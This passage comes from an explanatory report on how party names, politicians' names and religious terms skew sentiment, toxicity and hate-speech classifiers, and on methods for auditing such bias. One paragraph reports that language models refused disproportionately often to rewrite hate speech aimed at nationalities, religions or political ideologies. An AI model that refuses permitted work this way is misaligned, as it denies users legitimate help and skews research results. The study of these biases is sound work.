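When the prompts named no party, the models' votes were closest to those of left-wing and progressive parties. The models' positions and their reactions to party names therefore leaned the same way, but the study did not test whether one causes the other.

Information about an author other than party can also affect a model's judgment. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* describes a 2025 study in which Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale varied the supposed author's nationality or attributed the text to another language model. OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and a Mistral model wrote statements on 24 controversial topics, then produced 192,000 ratings of their agreement with the statements. When no author was named, the four models' ratings matched more than 90% of the time.

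Attributing a statement to "a person from China" reduced agreement in all four models, including the Chinese one, DeepSeek. Its agreement fell by up to 75% on geopolitical topics such as Taiwan's sovereignty, though this is an extreme case. Like the votes on motions, these ratings measure whether a model accepts an argument, so they are only indirect evidence about opinion classifiers.

### Politicians' names in a Polish sentiment model

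Plisiecki and colleagues tested a sentiment classifier they had trained on 10,000 Polish social media texts rated by 20 psychology students. The classifier was accurate overall, and its scores on new texts correlated at 0.87 with human ratings. The researchers chose 24 politicians who appeared in trust polls in October and November 2023 and ran each name through the classifier, first alone and then in neutral and political sentences.

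Their regressions weighted each politician by the number of training texts that mentioned them, which left 22 of the 24 because two were never mentioned. Party alone explained 49% of the variance in the scores for bare names. With five political groups and only 22 politicians, randomly assigned parties would explain about 19% on average. When the researchers reshuffled the politicians' scores 100,000 times, party explained at least 49% of the variance about 5.1% of the time (*p* = 0.051), so the evidence for an effect of party alone is borderline.

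Adding gender raised the explained share to about two-thirds and lowered the *p*-value to 0.008. But the sample contained only two women, so their apparent advantage of almost 10 points on the 100-point scale may come from those particular politicians rather than their gender.

The party differences were smaller in the political sentences, where politicians from the four opposition groups scored 2.3 to 2.7 points higher than those from the governing coalition, United Right. A difference of this size would change few labels, but it could distort a study that compares the average sentiment of thousands of texts about each party, because the errors all go in the same direction.

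The order of the parties doesn't match a simple left-right bias. After controlling for gender, the bare names of politicians from Confederation, a right-wing to far-right opposition party, scored 6.2 points higher than those from the governing United Right. Names from the centrist Civic Coalition scored 5.8 points higher than United Right's, and those from the New Left only 3.0 points higher. The estimate for Confederation is imprecise, but the pattern looks more like bias against the government than bias against the right.

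A short questionnaire supports the same conclusion. Fifteen of the 20 annotators answered it, and all 15 agreed that gay and lesbian people should be free to live as they wish. If social views like these had driven the classifier's scores, Confederation, the most socially conservative party, should have scored near the bottom.

### Ideology in two large audits

The most extensive evidence on politicians' names comes from two audits by Elbouanani and colleagues. Their 2025 audit combined the names of 1,319 politicians with 450 news sentences in English, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Chinese. Seven models then labelled the sentiment towards each politician. In all 42 combinations of model and language, some sentences got different labels depending on the name.

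On average, politicians from the left, centre-left and centre received more favourable labels than those from the right and far right. Adolf Hitler (−0.81), the British far-right politician Nick Griffin (−0.36), Marine Le Pen (−0.28) and Donald Trump (−0.23) had some of the most negative scores. If negative, neutral and positive count as −1, 0 and +1, Trump's score is equivalent to a label one step lower than average in 23% of sentences. The highest scores were much closer to zero, including +0.13 for John F. Kennedy and +0.12 for Jacinda Ardern, the former prime minister of New Zealand.

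The scores did not always fall from left to right. In English, French and Spanish, Llama 3 70B rated far-left politicians lower than those from the left, centre-left and centre. In Arabic, GPT-4o mini rated far-right politicians more favourably than right-wing ones (*p* = 0.0074). The audit reports the same pattern for GPT-4o mini in English and Chinese, but its figures for those two languages are identical, so one set is probably a copying error.

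For the 2026 audit, Elbouanani and colleagues tested 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on the names of 984 politicians. They ran the tests in English, Russian and Chinese, and added three tasks to sentiment classification: judging a politician's leadership, the motive behind a policy and the seriousness of misconduct.

Politicians from the left, centre-left and centre had an average score of +0.040, compared with −0.052 for the right and far right. These scores are standardised, so they show that the groups differ but not how many labels changed. Trump scored lowest (−0.87), followed by Silvio Berlusconi (−0.63) and Le Pen (−0.52). Ardern scored highest (+0.55), ahead of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny (+0.50).

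The result also depended on the task. When the models classified the motive behind a policy as public good, populism or lobbying, far-right politicians averaged −0.131 and everyone else +0.017. People often describe far-right parties as populist, so the models probably learned this association from their training text. On leadership, far-right politicians scored slightly higher than the others (+0.017 against −0.003), a reversal that an audit of sentiment alone would not have shown.

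Labels tended to be less accurate for names with strong associations in either direction. Sentences about Trump, Ardern, Navalny and Hillary Clinton were in the least accurately labelled quarter in more than 45% of the tested combinations, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The average loss was small, at 0.03 for Navalny on the F1 scale from 0 to 1. The "correct" labels were those that GPT-5.1 was asked to imply when it wrote the sentences, so they are a weaker standard than labels from people.

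### Gender, language and model size

Gender affected scores about as much as ideology did in the 2026 audit. Women averaged +0.075 and men −0.019, a gap of 0.094, compared with 0.092 between the two ideological groups. On leadership, the ten highest-scoring politicians were all women, although women made up about 20% of the list. The invented control names in the 2025 audit showed a smaller gap in the same direction, averaging +0.03 for female names and −0.01 for male ones. At least some of the gender effect therefore doesn't depend on the models' associations with particular politicians.

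Both audits found stronger name effects in English than in Russian or Chinese. In the 2026 audit, the average score, ignoring sign, was 0.203 in English, 0.088 in Russian and 0.085 in Chinese. These averages appear to cover countries and companies as well as politicians. In the 2025 audit, French and Spanish resembled English, while Arabic resembled Russian and Chinese.

A model may show a weaker effect in Arabic or Chinese because it recognises fewer names in that script, rather than because it is fairer in that language. Aya Expanse 32B, a model designed for many languages, also had strong name effects in Arabic, Russian and Chinese. Elbouanani and colleagues suggest that this is because its developers relied heavily on training data translated from languages such as English.

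Larger models tended to show larger effects. In the 2025 audit, Llama 3 70B and Qwen 72B separated left from right more strongly than their smaller versions did. The larger Qwen model was also more consistent across languages. In the 2026 audit, the average size of the scores was 0.105 for larger models and 0.076 for smaller ones. Larger models usually contain more information about public figures, so a name can trigger more associations.

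The evidence on instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, is less certain. The 2026 audit reports an average score size of 0.346 for instruction-tuned models and 0.432 for base models, which have not had this training. But it also gives the same two figures for the variation between languages, and in one place it describes the base models' bias as weaker. Its charts do show smaller effects in the tuned versions of Qwen3 8B and 14B. The left-right pattern appeared in both kinds of model, so instruction tuning may have reduced it but probably did not remove it.

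Newer models did not clearly do better either. In the 2026 audit, newer Qwen models had slightly larger scores than older ones of the same size (0.217 compared with 0.182).

### How much independent support the pattern has

The agreement between these studies is less impressive than the number of studies suggests, because they tested many of the same models:

| Study | Llama 3 | GPT-4o | Mistral 7B | Qwen | Aya Expanse |
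|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vallejo Vera and Driggers | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Elbouanani and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Elbouanani and colleagues, 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some models in the columns, such as Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o mini, are closely related to others. All four studies used some version of Llama 3. The two audits also share two authors and use the same method to choose politicians and assign them to the left or right, so an error in that method would affect both. The audits are best treated as one line of research with a large follow-up.

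The Austrian and parliamentary studies come from separate teams and use different texts, but the Austrian study measures what models expect parties to think about immigration, while the parliamentary study measures which proposals they support. Neither directly confirms that sentiment classifiers rate right-wing politicians too negatively. The Polish study measured sentiment, but its results did not follow a left-right order.

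Together, the studies suggest that in models from about 2023 to early 2025, the names of prominent right-wing and far-right politicians tended to lower sentiment labels, especially in English and in larger models. The evidence is much weaker for other tasks, for less famous politicians and for the claim that ideology itself is the cause.

### Gender, fame and scandal as rival explanations

Differences in gender explain little of the left-right gap. In the 2026 audit, women made up 23% of politicians from the left, centre-left and centre, and 13% of those from the right and far right. If the gender gap of 0.094 were the same in both groups, this imbalance would account for about 0.010 of the observed left-right gap of 0.092, or about a ninth.

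Fame probably affects the size of the scores more than their direction. Far-right politicians were rarer in the news, so the 2025 audit probably included some fairly obscure ones to fill its quotas for each political position. The models should have learned less about such people, which would move the group's average closer to zero. Fame can help explain why Trump and Le Pen had such extreme scores, but not why the far-right group scored low on average.

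Scandals and other bad publicity are a more serious alternative explanation. By the time the 2026 audit appeared, courts had convicted four of its five lowest-scoring politicians: Trump of falsifying business records, Berlusconi of tax fraud, Le Pen of embezzlement and the former Ukrainian president Viktor Yanukovych of treason. The verdicts against Trump and Le Pen came too late to be in some of the models' training data, but the news had covered the accusations for years. A model may have learned to associate their names with crime, whatever their ideology. Neither audit measured the tone of each politician's news coverage or compared politicians with and without scandals within the same party.

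In the 2025 audit, replacing real politicians' names with invented ones made the left-right pattern largely disappear. Scores for the invented names ranged only from −0.057 to +0.036, compared with −0.81 to +0.14 for the real ones, so the effect must come mainly from what the models have learned about real people. But the comparison can't separate the effects of party, scandals, record in office and fame, because an invented politician has none of these.

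The 2025 audit also grouped politicians by how similarly the models labelled them. The clearest division was between those associated with liberal democracies and those potentially aligned with authoritarian rule, which could explain some of the apparent difference between left and right.

Plisiecki and colleagues tried to account for politicians' reputations. In their data, public trust alone explained 19.5% of the variance in the name scores. When they added trust and the average sentiment of the training texts about each politician to the regression with party and gender, the gap between Civic Coalition and United Right fell only from 5.8 to 5.2 points. But half the politicians appeared in no more than about eight training texts, so the sentiment measure is unreliable. It also came from the same annotators whose possible bias the researchers suspected, so it should have captured any tendency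 to rate texts about United Right too harshly. Its weak result therefore counts against both annotator bias and hostile texts as explanations for the gap.

A name can also change a model's output because the model's training data is out of date. Zhou and Tan (2023), in *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, swapped the names of Trump, Joe Biden and two other presidents in more than 240,000 news articles and compared automatic summaries of each version. Summaries of the Biden versions were more likely to contain the words "Vice President", even for articles from 2021, when Biden was president for most of the year. The summarisers had trained on news from 2007 to 2015. Zhou and Tan decline to call their results evidence of bias against Trump or conservatives.

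An auditor could separate some of these causes by comparing equally well-known politicians from the same party, only one of whom has been involved in a major scandal. If both score low, the party or its ideology is the more likely cause, but if only the politician involved in the scandal does, the scandal is more likely. The auditor could also test versions of a model trained before and after a scandal became public, although other differences between the versions might affect the result.

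### What the tests leave out

None of these studies shows how the leading models of late 2026 respond to the names of parties and politicians. The newest model they tested, Qwen3, came out in April 2025. The 2026 audit excluded closed models such as GPT and Gemini because running 1.9 billion prompts through paid services would have cost too much.

The older results can't reliably predict whether the effects are larger or smaller in current models. The effects grew with model size, so they could be larger now. But instruction tuning may have reduced them, and developers have since changed their training methods. Anyone using a newer model would need to test it.

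None of these studies tested whether a politician's name changes a hate-speech or toxicity label, although Prabhakaran and colleagues did so in 2019 with a much older model. The two large audits used single sentences, so they can't show whether a name matters less in a full article, which gives more evidence of the writer's opinion. No study of politicians' names had people label every sentence with the name blanked out, so when changing the name changed the prediction, it is often unclear which prediction was wrong.

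## What tests of religious and community terms have found

### How toxicity classifiers learned to react to "Muslim"

Early neural toxicity classifiers often gave high scores to harmless comments that mentioned a minority group. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the problem to their training data, 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. Some words appeared much more often in the toxic comments than in the rest:

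| Word | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Estimated chance that a comment with the word is toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |
| islam | 0.10% | 0.08% | 12% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |

The last column is a rough estimate from Bayes' rule. It assumes that 9.6% of all comments were toxic, as in the study's test set.

By this estimate, about four in five comments containing "muslim" were harmless, but the word still doubled the chance that a comment was toxic. Only about 130 comments used the word, and about 25 of those were toxic. Dixon and colleagues explain that a neural network can learn to use context, but that training on so few examples doesn't force it to, so it overgeneralises from the word. Comment length probably added to the problem. Toxic comments tended to be short, so "I am a Muslim" had two features that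 the classifier associated with abuse.

To measure the effect, Dixon and colleagues put 51 community terms into templates such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [term]". The classifier's AUC on the resulting 77,000 sentences was 0.952, almost as high as its 0.960 on ordinary comments. The paper shows why a good AUC can be misleading with an invented example, in which a classifier gives inflated scores to every comment containing the word "short". Within that set, it still ranks toxic comments above harmless ones, with an AUC of 0.93, the same as for comments containing "tall" or "average". The AUC for all three sets combined is only 0.79, because some harmless comments with "short" score higher than toxic comments with "tall". An auditor who calculated separate AUCs for comments about Muslims, Christians and Hindus could miss the same fault.

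Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, added more measures that don't depend on a threshold. They also released a large set of real comments in which crowd workers had marked references to identity groups, so researchers could look for the bias outside artificial templates.

In 2020, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained a neural network on posts from a white supremacist forum, then swapped the group named in sentences whose label should depend only on an adjective. The swaps changed the hate score by an average of 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. They attribute false alarms on words like "Muslim" and "Jew" partly to imbalances in training data. On such a forum, a mention of Jews may well signal hostility, but a classifier that learns this rule will make many mistakes on a news site or in a religious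 discussion group.

### A reaction that survived retraining

Developers soon began training classifiers to avoid these false alarms. In *Towards Procedural Fairness*, Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) studied a public toxicity classifier trained on more than 1.8 million comments with a method that reduces bias on harmless sentences about identity groups. They examined whether it still reacted to a group's name when the rest of the sentence was neutral or friendly.

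The researchers filled the template "They are …" with 100 adjectives at each of five levels, from very negative to very positive. For each level, they averaged the classifier's internal representations of the sentences to get a direction in the representation space. They then calculated whether moving each of 1,000 random tweets slightly in that direction would raise its toxicity score. The score would rise for 87% of tweets using the direction from very negative adjectives, 47% using the one from negative adjectives, and none using those from neutral or positive adjectives, which is how a toxicity classifier should behave.

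When the subject was "Muslims", "Gay people" or "Black people" instead of "They", the toxicity score became sensitive even to neutral and positive adjectives. A friendly sentence like "Muslims are wonderful" could therefore raise a text's toxicity score. Negative adjectives affected the threat score only when the subject was "Muslims". But when the subject was "Disabled people", even very negative adjectives had no effect on the toxicity score.

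This method shows whether a score would rise, but not how much it would rise or how many labels would change. Nejadgholi and colleagues also tested only one sentence pattern.

### Current language models on identical sentences

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) provides the best recent evidence. In September 2026, Wang and Song tested DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash as zero-shot hate-speech classifiers. They used HateCheck, a public collection of test sentences, and selected the 421 templates that exist in identical form for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Of these, 325 are hateful and 96 are harmless.

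For each group $g$, they calculated the excess error. If $e_{tg}$ is 1 when the model mislabels template $t$ for group $g$ and 0 when it doesn't, the excess error over a set of templates $T$ is:

$$\Delta_g=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\Big(e_{tg}-\frac{1}{6}\sum_{h\neq g}e_{th}\Big)$$

If a model misses 4% of the hateful sentences (13 of 325) when they concern Muslims and an average of 2% when they concern the other six groups, its excess error for Muslims is 2 percentage points.

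None of the four models missed significantly more hate against Muslims than against the other groups. Differences in false alarms between groups largely disappeared when the wording was the same. On the full HateCheck collection, some groups appear to have more false alarms because only their sentences include reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of a group use about themselves. Without matched sentences, an auditor would mistake this difference in the test material for an effect of the group's name.

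The models did have other weaknesses. Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 also missed hate against immigrants 2.9 points more often. It treated "Allowing any more immigrants into government will ruin our country" as legitimate commentary on immigration policy, although HateCheck counts the sentence as hateful. Models could also mistake hostility towards religious groups for political opinion.

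These results suggest that the word "Muslim" alone no longer triggers many false alarms in models like these. But the set of harmless sentences is small, so one extra mistake changes a group's error rate by about a percentage point. HateCheck has been public since 2021, so its sentences may have been in the models' training data. Most importantly, the sentences are short and explicit, and all four models labelled at least 95% correctly when hateful and harmless sentences were weighted equally. The open models that Debevc and colleagues tested did much worse on hate against Muslims, so a model that does well on HateCheck may still do badly on other text.

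Coded language is one reason for caution. *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* (2025) used GPT-4 to score posts for hatred of Muslims. How the model rated "mohammedan", an outdated and sometimes disrespectful word for a Muslim, depended on the rest of the post. In one post it ignored "abdul", which human annotators recognised as an insult, probably because it treated the word as a name.

The instructions can also change how well a model detects hate against particular groups. Wang and Song repeated their test with HateCheck's definition of hate speech in the prompt. This didn't close the gap for women, even though the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. One model missed more hate against immigrants, whom the definition doesn't mention. An auditor of Indian text should therefore check whether the instructions mention caste as well as religion, since a model might otherwise miss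 abuse of Dalits, members of castes once treated as "untouchable".

An audit should count refusals separately. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) tested nine models by asking them to rewrite hate speech without the hatred. The models refused disproportionately often when the text targeted a nationality, religion or political ideology. The task was rewriting rather than classification, but if a model also refuses to label such texts and a researcher drops the missing answers, hatred of religious groups will look rarer than it is.

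Other recent work on religion tests what models write and decide. *MIRAGE* (2026), for example, gives six leading models matched prompts that mention Muslims, Christians, Jews, Hindus or secular people and compares the models' answers and decisions. Such answers are only indirect evidence about classifiers, as are votes on parliamentary motions.

### Thirteen Bengali sentiment tools

The audit of Bengali sentiment tools by Das and colleagues shows that religious bias can run in either direction. In November 2022, they searched two websites where programmers share code and found 33 such tools, 13 of which they could run or rebuild. These are mostly small classifiers trained on social media posts, news or reviews, so the results don't apply to large language models.

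The researchers rescaled each tool's output to run from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). They then ran all 13 tools on the 11,724 matched pairs with explicit Hindu and Muslim labels. The scores did not follow a bell curve, so they chose the Wilcoxon signed-rank test over the *t*-test, with a strict cut-off of 0.0025 for the *p*-value. They also split the sentences into ten parts and repeated the test on each. A tool counted as consistently biased if the difference was significant in at least eight of the ten parts:

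| Result | Number of tools |
|---|---|
| Consistently lower scores for Hindu sentences | 5 |
| Consistently lower scores for Muslim sentences | 4 |
| Lower scores for Hindu sentences in 3 of the 10 parts | 1 |
| Lower scores for Muslim sentences in 4 of the 10 parts | 1 |
| No difference in any part | 2 |

An average over all 13 tools would hide most of these differences. Suppose the five tools each score Hindu sentences 0.10 lower than Muslim sentences, the four do the reverse, and the rest show no difference. The average gap is then less than 0.01, although nine of the tools have a gap of 0.10. A researcher who uses one of the five might report that posts about Hindus are more negative, while a colleague who uses one of the four reports the opposite from the same posts.

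The audit gives stronger evidence for the direction of these biases than for their size. Each of the ten parts contained more than 1,000 pairs, so even a very small difference could pass the test if it was consistent.

Changing a single word can still have a large effect on a score. Das and colleagues gave one tool two versions of a sentence meaning "I talked to elder sister yesterday", which expresses no opinion. The version with *didi*, the Hindu word, scored 0.00003, and the one with *apa*, the Muslim word, scored 0.99. Yet this tool was one of the four that gave Muslim sentences lower scores overall, so an auditor who tested only this pair would have got the direction of its bias wrong.

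The low score for *didi* might come from politics, because the tool's training data included social media and news sites, where "Didi" can mean the politician Mamata Banerjee. The audit did not test this explanation. It also provides little evidence about kinship words and given names in general. Because the sentences containing them were not in matched pairs, Das and colleagues averaged a sample of them and added the result to the religion test as a single pair. The counts in the table therefore show the effect of explicit religious labels.

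#### Why the direction can't be assumed

Most people in Bangladesh are Muslim, and Das and colleagues cite research in which online hate speech there targeted Hindus and ethnic minorities. They therefore tested for differences in both directions. An auditor familiar with research from Europe or North America might test only for lower scores for Muslims, which would have missed the bias in five tools.

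The developers' own religion did not clearly explain the results either. Among the seven tools whose developers disclosed their backgrounds, both tools with Hindu developers favoured Hindu sentences. Of the five with Muslim developers, two favoured Muslim sentences, one favoured Hindu sentences and two showed no consistent bias. The test for a link gave a *p*-value of 0.15.

With so few tools, this is weak evidence against a link. Three of the seven tools favoured Hindu sentences. If the developers' religion made no difference, there would still be a one-in-seven chance that both tools with Hindu developers were among those three. Even if those two had been the only tools to favour Hindu sentences, the probability would have been 1 in 21, far above the study's cut-off. The audit therefore can't show whether developers' backgrounds matter, and an auditor shouldn't use those backgrounds to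 predict a tool's bias.

### When a religious word counts as support for a party

Classifiers of political leaning can make a different mistake with religious terms. In *Unraveling the Dynamics of Television Debates and Social Media Engagement*, Garimella and Datta (2024) studied the Twitter audience of an Indian news debate show. They built a classifier to identify supporters of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), India's ruling Hindu nationalist party, from the words, hashtags, links and account names in their tweets.

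The researchers checked the classifier's predictions for 500 users by hand. It had wrongly labelled nine people as pro-BJP, most of whom had used the word "Hindu" in a non-political sense. Someone who wished friends a happy Hindu festival might therefore appear in the results as a BJP supporter.

The nine people made up only 3.4% of the 262 users who did not support the party. The classifier more often made the opposite mistake, missing 31 of 238 supporters. Garimella and Datta then applied it to 50,580 users and counted 24,149 as pro-BJP. If the error rates stayed the same, about 800 to 1,000 of those people were not supporters. If most of these misclassified users had also written about Hindus, the mistakes would mainly affect one religious group.

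Nine cases can't show how much weight the classifier gives the word "Hindu". Many users it labelled correctly may also have written about Hindus. An auditor could test the word's effect by changing "Hindu festival" to "village festival" in a user's tweets and running the classifier again.

The study's definition of a BJP supporter includes Hindu religious accounts, so labelling someone who posts only about temple rituals as pro-BJP could count as correct. The nine errors may therefore understate how often the classifier confuses religion with politics. Garimella and Datta also report that BJP supporters tweeted more about religion than other users did, but part of that difference may come from counting religious accounts as supporters.

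Terms that concern Muslims can become signals of support for the BJP's opponents. Chakraborty, Goyal and Mukherjee (2022), in *Fast Few shot Self-attentive Semi-supervised Political Inclination Prediction*, trained a classifier on the Twitter followers of Indian parties and used it to estimate the leaning of people who used 30 popular hashtags. To check the results, a doctoral student read tweets with each hashtag and labelled the hashtag's leaning by hand. The student assigned #HindusLivesMatter to the BJP, and #Islamophobia and #MobLynching to Congress, the main opposition party. The classifier agreed with the student's labels for 25 of the 30 hashtags.

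That may fairly describe each hashtag's users as a group, but it is a poor basis for judging one person, because a Muslim who reports an assault with #Islamophobia may support neither party. The classifier chose the correct party out of three for 81.9% of individual accounts. An auditor would need to know whether it was less accurate for people who write about religion and never mention a party.

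The same check makes sense wherever a community and a political movement overlap in the training data. For example, a classifier that detects support for an independent Sikh state might react to the word "Sikh", and one that detects Republican voters might react to "church".

### Classifiers of hostility to one religion

Some researchers build classifiers to detect hostility towards a single religion. These classifiers have to distinguish attacks on people from criticism of a belief or a party, which is difficult when the same argument contains all three.

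Singh and Chandra (2025), in *HP-BERT*, trained a classifier to find anti-Hindu tweets about COVID-19. People labelled 2,000 of the 8,000 tweets in their dataset. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled the other 6,000, and people then checked those labels. The classifier reached 94.7% accuracy on held-out tweets from this dataset.

The study's examples of anti-Hindu tweets show that the category is too broad. One criticizes the government, saying that "Modi and the BJP must take full blame" for infections after they allowed Hindu festivals to go ahead. Another expresses disgust at Hindus as a group and clearly belongs. A third defends Hindus by asking why people blame the Kumbh Mela, a huge Hindu pilgrimage, and not other gatherings.

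The high accuracy does not show that the classifier can tell these apart, because Singh and Chandra used different keywords to collect each kind of tweet. The keywords for hostile tweets included "cow urine" and "Kumbh", while those for positive or neutral tweets included "yoga", "namaste" and "blood donation". A classifier could score well by recognising these topics without learning to recognise hostility.

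The classifier flagged 11,564 of 27.4 million tweets from six countries. Common phrases in the flagged tweets included "stop hinduphobia" and "hindu temple attacked", which suggests that the classifier often flagged people objecting to hostility. Another common phrase was "dismantling global hindutva", the name of a 2021 academic conference on Hindu nationalism. Criticising Hindu nationalism is different from attacking Hindus, although one tweet can do both.

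HateBERT, a general classifier of abusive language, flagged only 951 of the 11,564 tweets, or 8%. Singh and Chandra attribute this to HateBERT failing to recognise culturally specific abuse. They may be partly right, since a model trained on English Reddit comments could easily miss an insult about cow urine. But HateBERT would also be likely to flag few tweets if many of them were political criticism or complaints about prejudice. To separate these explanations, people would have to label a random sample of the 11,564 tweets by what each one attacks.

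The distinction affects the study's main conclusion. The monthly number of flagged tweets in India rose and fell with COVID-19 cases (a correlation of 0.43), which Singh and Chandra see as evidence that the pandemic increased anti-Hindu sentiment. But people also criticise their government more when infections rise. If the classifier counts some of that criticism as anti-Hindu, the correlation could appear even if hostility towards Hindus stayed the same.

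The prompt in *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* could cause similar confusion. Its scale runs from 0, for no hate or negativity, to 1, for extreme hate speech towards Muslims. The prompt has no rule for a post that criticises a religious doctrine or an Islamist party without attacking Muslims. Such a post is negative, so a model could reasonably score it well above zero.

An auditor can test for these confusions with sentences that share a subject but attack different things. For a classifier of hostility towards Hindus, a small set might look like this:

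| What the sentence does | Example | Should the classifier flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| Criticises a belief | Cow urine does not cure COVID-19. | No |
| Criticises a party | The BJP should have cancelled the festival. | No |
| Attacks people | Hindus are spreading the virus on purpose. | Yes |
| Reports hostility | Vandals attacked a Hindu temple last night. | No |
| Objects to hostility | Stop blaming Hindus for the virus. | No |

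The third and fifth sentences both link Hindus with the virus, so a classifier that relies on keywords will probably give them the same label. Each religion needs its own examples. A test for antisemitism should include criticism of the Israeli government, and one for hostility towards Muslims should include criticism of an Islamist party. The set should also include attacks on a religious group that are presented as criticism of a party or state, such as a post that blames all Jews for an Israeli policy. Otherwise, a classifier could pass by labelling every sentence with a political word as harmless.

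## Checking errors on real political and religious text

To measure how much harm a classifier does in practice, an auditor needs real posts that people have labelled. A classifier can pass a swap test and still make many mistakes about one group, for example because it misses coded insults. It can also fail a swap test and do little harm. If a party's name shifts every score by 0.05 but only 2% of real posts score that close to the threshold, the name changes at most 2% of the labels.

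### Drawing the sample

The auditor should choose posts at random from the collection that the classifier will label. Checking only the posts that the classifier flagged would reveal its false alarms but none of its misses. A simple random sample may contain very few posts about a small party, so the auditor should use a stratified sample, sorting the posts by target, such as a party or religious community, and drawing at random from each group.

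A classifier may detect hostility towards Muslims well and still mislabel posts written by Muslims. To check for this, the auditor needs to know each writer's religion, and EU law restricts the use of that information.

If only 1% of posts are hateful, a random sample of 500 will contain about five hateful posts. To find more, the auditor can draw more heavily from posts with high scores, as long as every post has some chance of selection and the auditor records that chance. A post with a 1-in-10 chance then counts as ten posts in the results.

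Each error rate depends on only part of the sample. If 40% of 500 posts about a party are negative, an auditor has only 200 posts from which to estimate the share of negative posts that the classifier labels correctly. If that share is 85%, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. With 200 negative posts for each of two parties, the auditor could only just distinguish 85% from 92%.

### A gap between parties that does not exist

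Suppose a sentiment classifier labels 1,000 posts about each of two parties, and 40% of the posts about each party are really negative:

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts | 400 | 400 |
| Of these, labelled negative | 340 (85%) | 368 (92%) |
| Other posts | 600 | 600 |
| Of these, labelled negative | 60 (10%) | 150 (25%) |
| Total labelled negative | 400 (40%) | 518 (51.8%) |
| Accuracy | 88% | 81.8% |

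The classifier labels posts about party B negative far more often than posts about party A, although the posts are equally negative. This bias can't be detected from the classifier's overall accuracy, which is about 85%.

A "positive" here is a post that the classifier labels negative. The false-positive rate is the share of non-negative posts that it labels negative, and the false-negative rate is the share of negative posts that it misses. The parties' false-positive rates differ by 15 percentage points and their false-negative rates by 7. An auditor who looked only at missed posts would conclude that the classifier works better for party B.

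With more than two groups, an auditor can use the false positive equality difference and the false negative equality difference, which *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) includes in its survey of bias measures. Each measure adds up the absolute differences between the groups' error rates and the overall rate. The total tends to grow with the number of groups, so the auditor should also report each group's rate.

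Party A's figure is correct only because 60 misses happen to cancel out 60 false alarms. If the true share of negative posts fell by 20 points to 20% for both parties, the classifier would report 25% for A and 38.4% for B, which are falls of only 15 and 13.4 points. Comparisons over time are therefore wrong too.

The auditor can also check how often a "negative" label is correct, which is 85% for party A (340 of 400) and 71% for party B (368 of 518). This figure depends on how common negative posts are, so equal error rates don't guarantee equally reliable labels. If the classifier had party A's error rates for both parties but only 10% of posts about B were negative, its "negative" labels for B would be correct only 49% of the time. A platform that removes posts based on these labels should pay particular attention to the false-positive rate, because each false positive removes a post that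 broke no rule.

### Checking the scores behind the labels

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that about 70% of the posts with a score of 0.7 are negative. The auditor can check this by sorting each group's posts into score bands and comparing the average score in each band with the share that people labelled negative. If 70% of the posts scoring around 0.7 are negative for party A but only 45% are for party B, those scores are too high for B.

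As the earlier example from Dixon and colleagues showed, a separate AUC for each group can miss such inflated scores. Borkan and colleagues therefore compare each group with the rest of the data, which they call the background. For a hate-speech classifier, their three AUC measures are:

| Measure | Posts it compares | What a low value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Hateful and harmless posts about the group | The classifier can't separate the two within this group |
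| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Hateful background posts and harmless posts about the group | False alarms about the group |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Harmless background posts and hateful posts about the group | Missed hate against the group |

Suppose two harmless posts about Muslims score 0.30 and 0.60, and two hateful ones score 0.80 and 0.90. Among the background posts, two harmless ones score 0.10 and 0.20, and two hateful ones score 0.50 and 0.70. The subgroup AUC is 1.0, because both hateful posts about Muslims score above both harmless ones. The BNSP AUC is also 1.0. But the harmless post at 0.60 scores above the hateful background post at 0.50, so only three of the four pairs are in the right order and the BPSN AUC is 0.75. Any threshold that catches both hateful background posts will also flag that harmless post.

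Borkan and colleagues found an extreme case in an early version of Perspective API, a public toxicity classifier. On template sentences containing "homosexual", the subgroup AUC was 0.98 but the BPSN AUC was 0.43, so a harmless sentence with the word scored higher than a toxic sentence without it more than half the time.

Smaller shifts may leave all three AUCs near 1. To detect them, Borkan and colleagues use the average equality gap, which compares the scores of harmless posts about the group with those of harmless background posts, and does the same for hateful posts. It ranges from −0.5 to +0.5. Zero means posts from the two sets are equally likely to score higher, and a positive value means the group's posts tend to score higher. In the example above, the gap is +0.5 for both harmless and hateful posts. A tiny but consistent shift could also produce +0.5, because the gap doesn't measure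 the shift's size.

Borkan and colleagues found lower AUCs and larger differences between groups on real comments than on the template sentences. The groups with the worst results were broadly the same in both tests. Templates can therefore help find the groups most at risk, but they may make a classifier look better than it is.

### A baseline that uses only the name

The auditor can calculate a name-only baseline to find out how much of a good result could come from the target's name. This baseline is the accuracy of a program that receives the name but not the text. For example, the program described earlier got 66% of the SemEval-2016 test tweets right by guessing each target's most common label, so a classifier that scores 70% on the same tweets may have learned little from the text.

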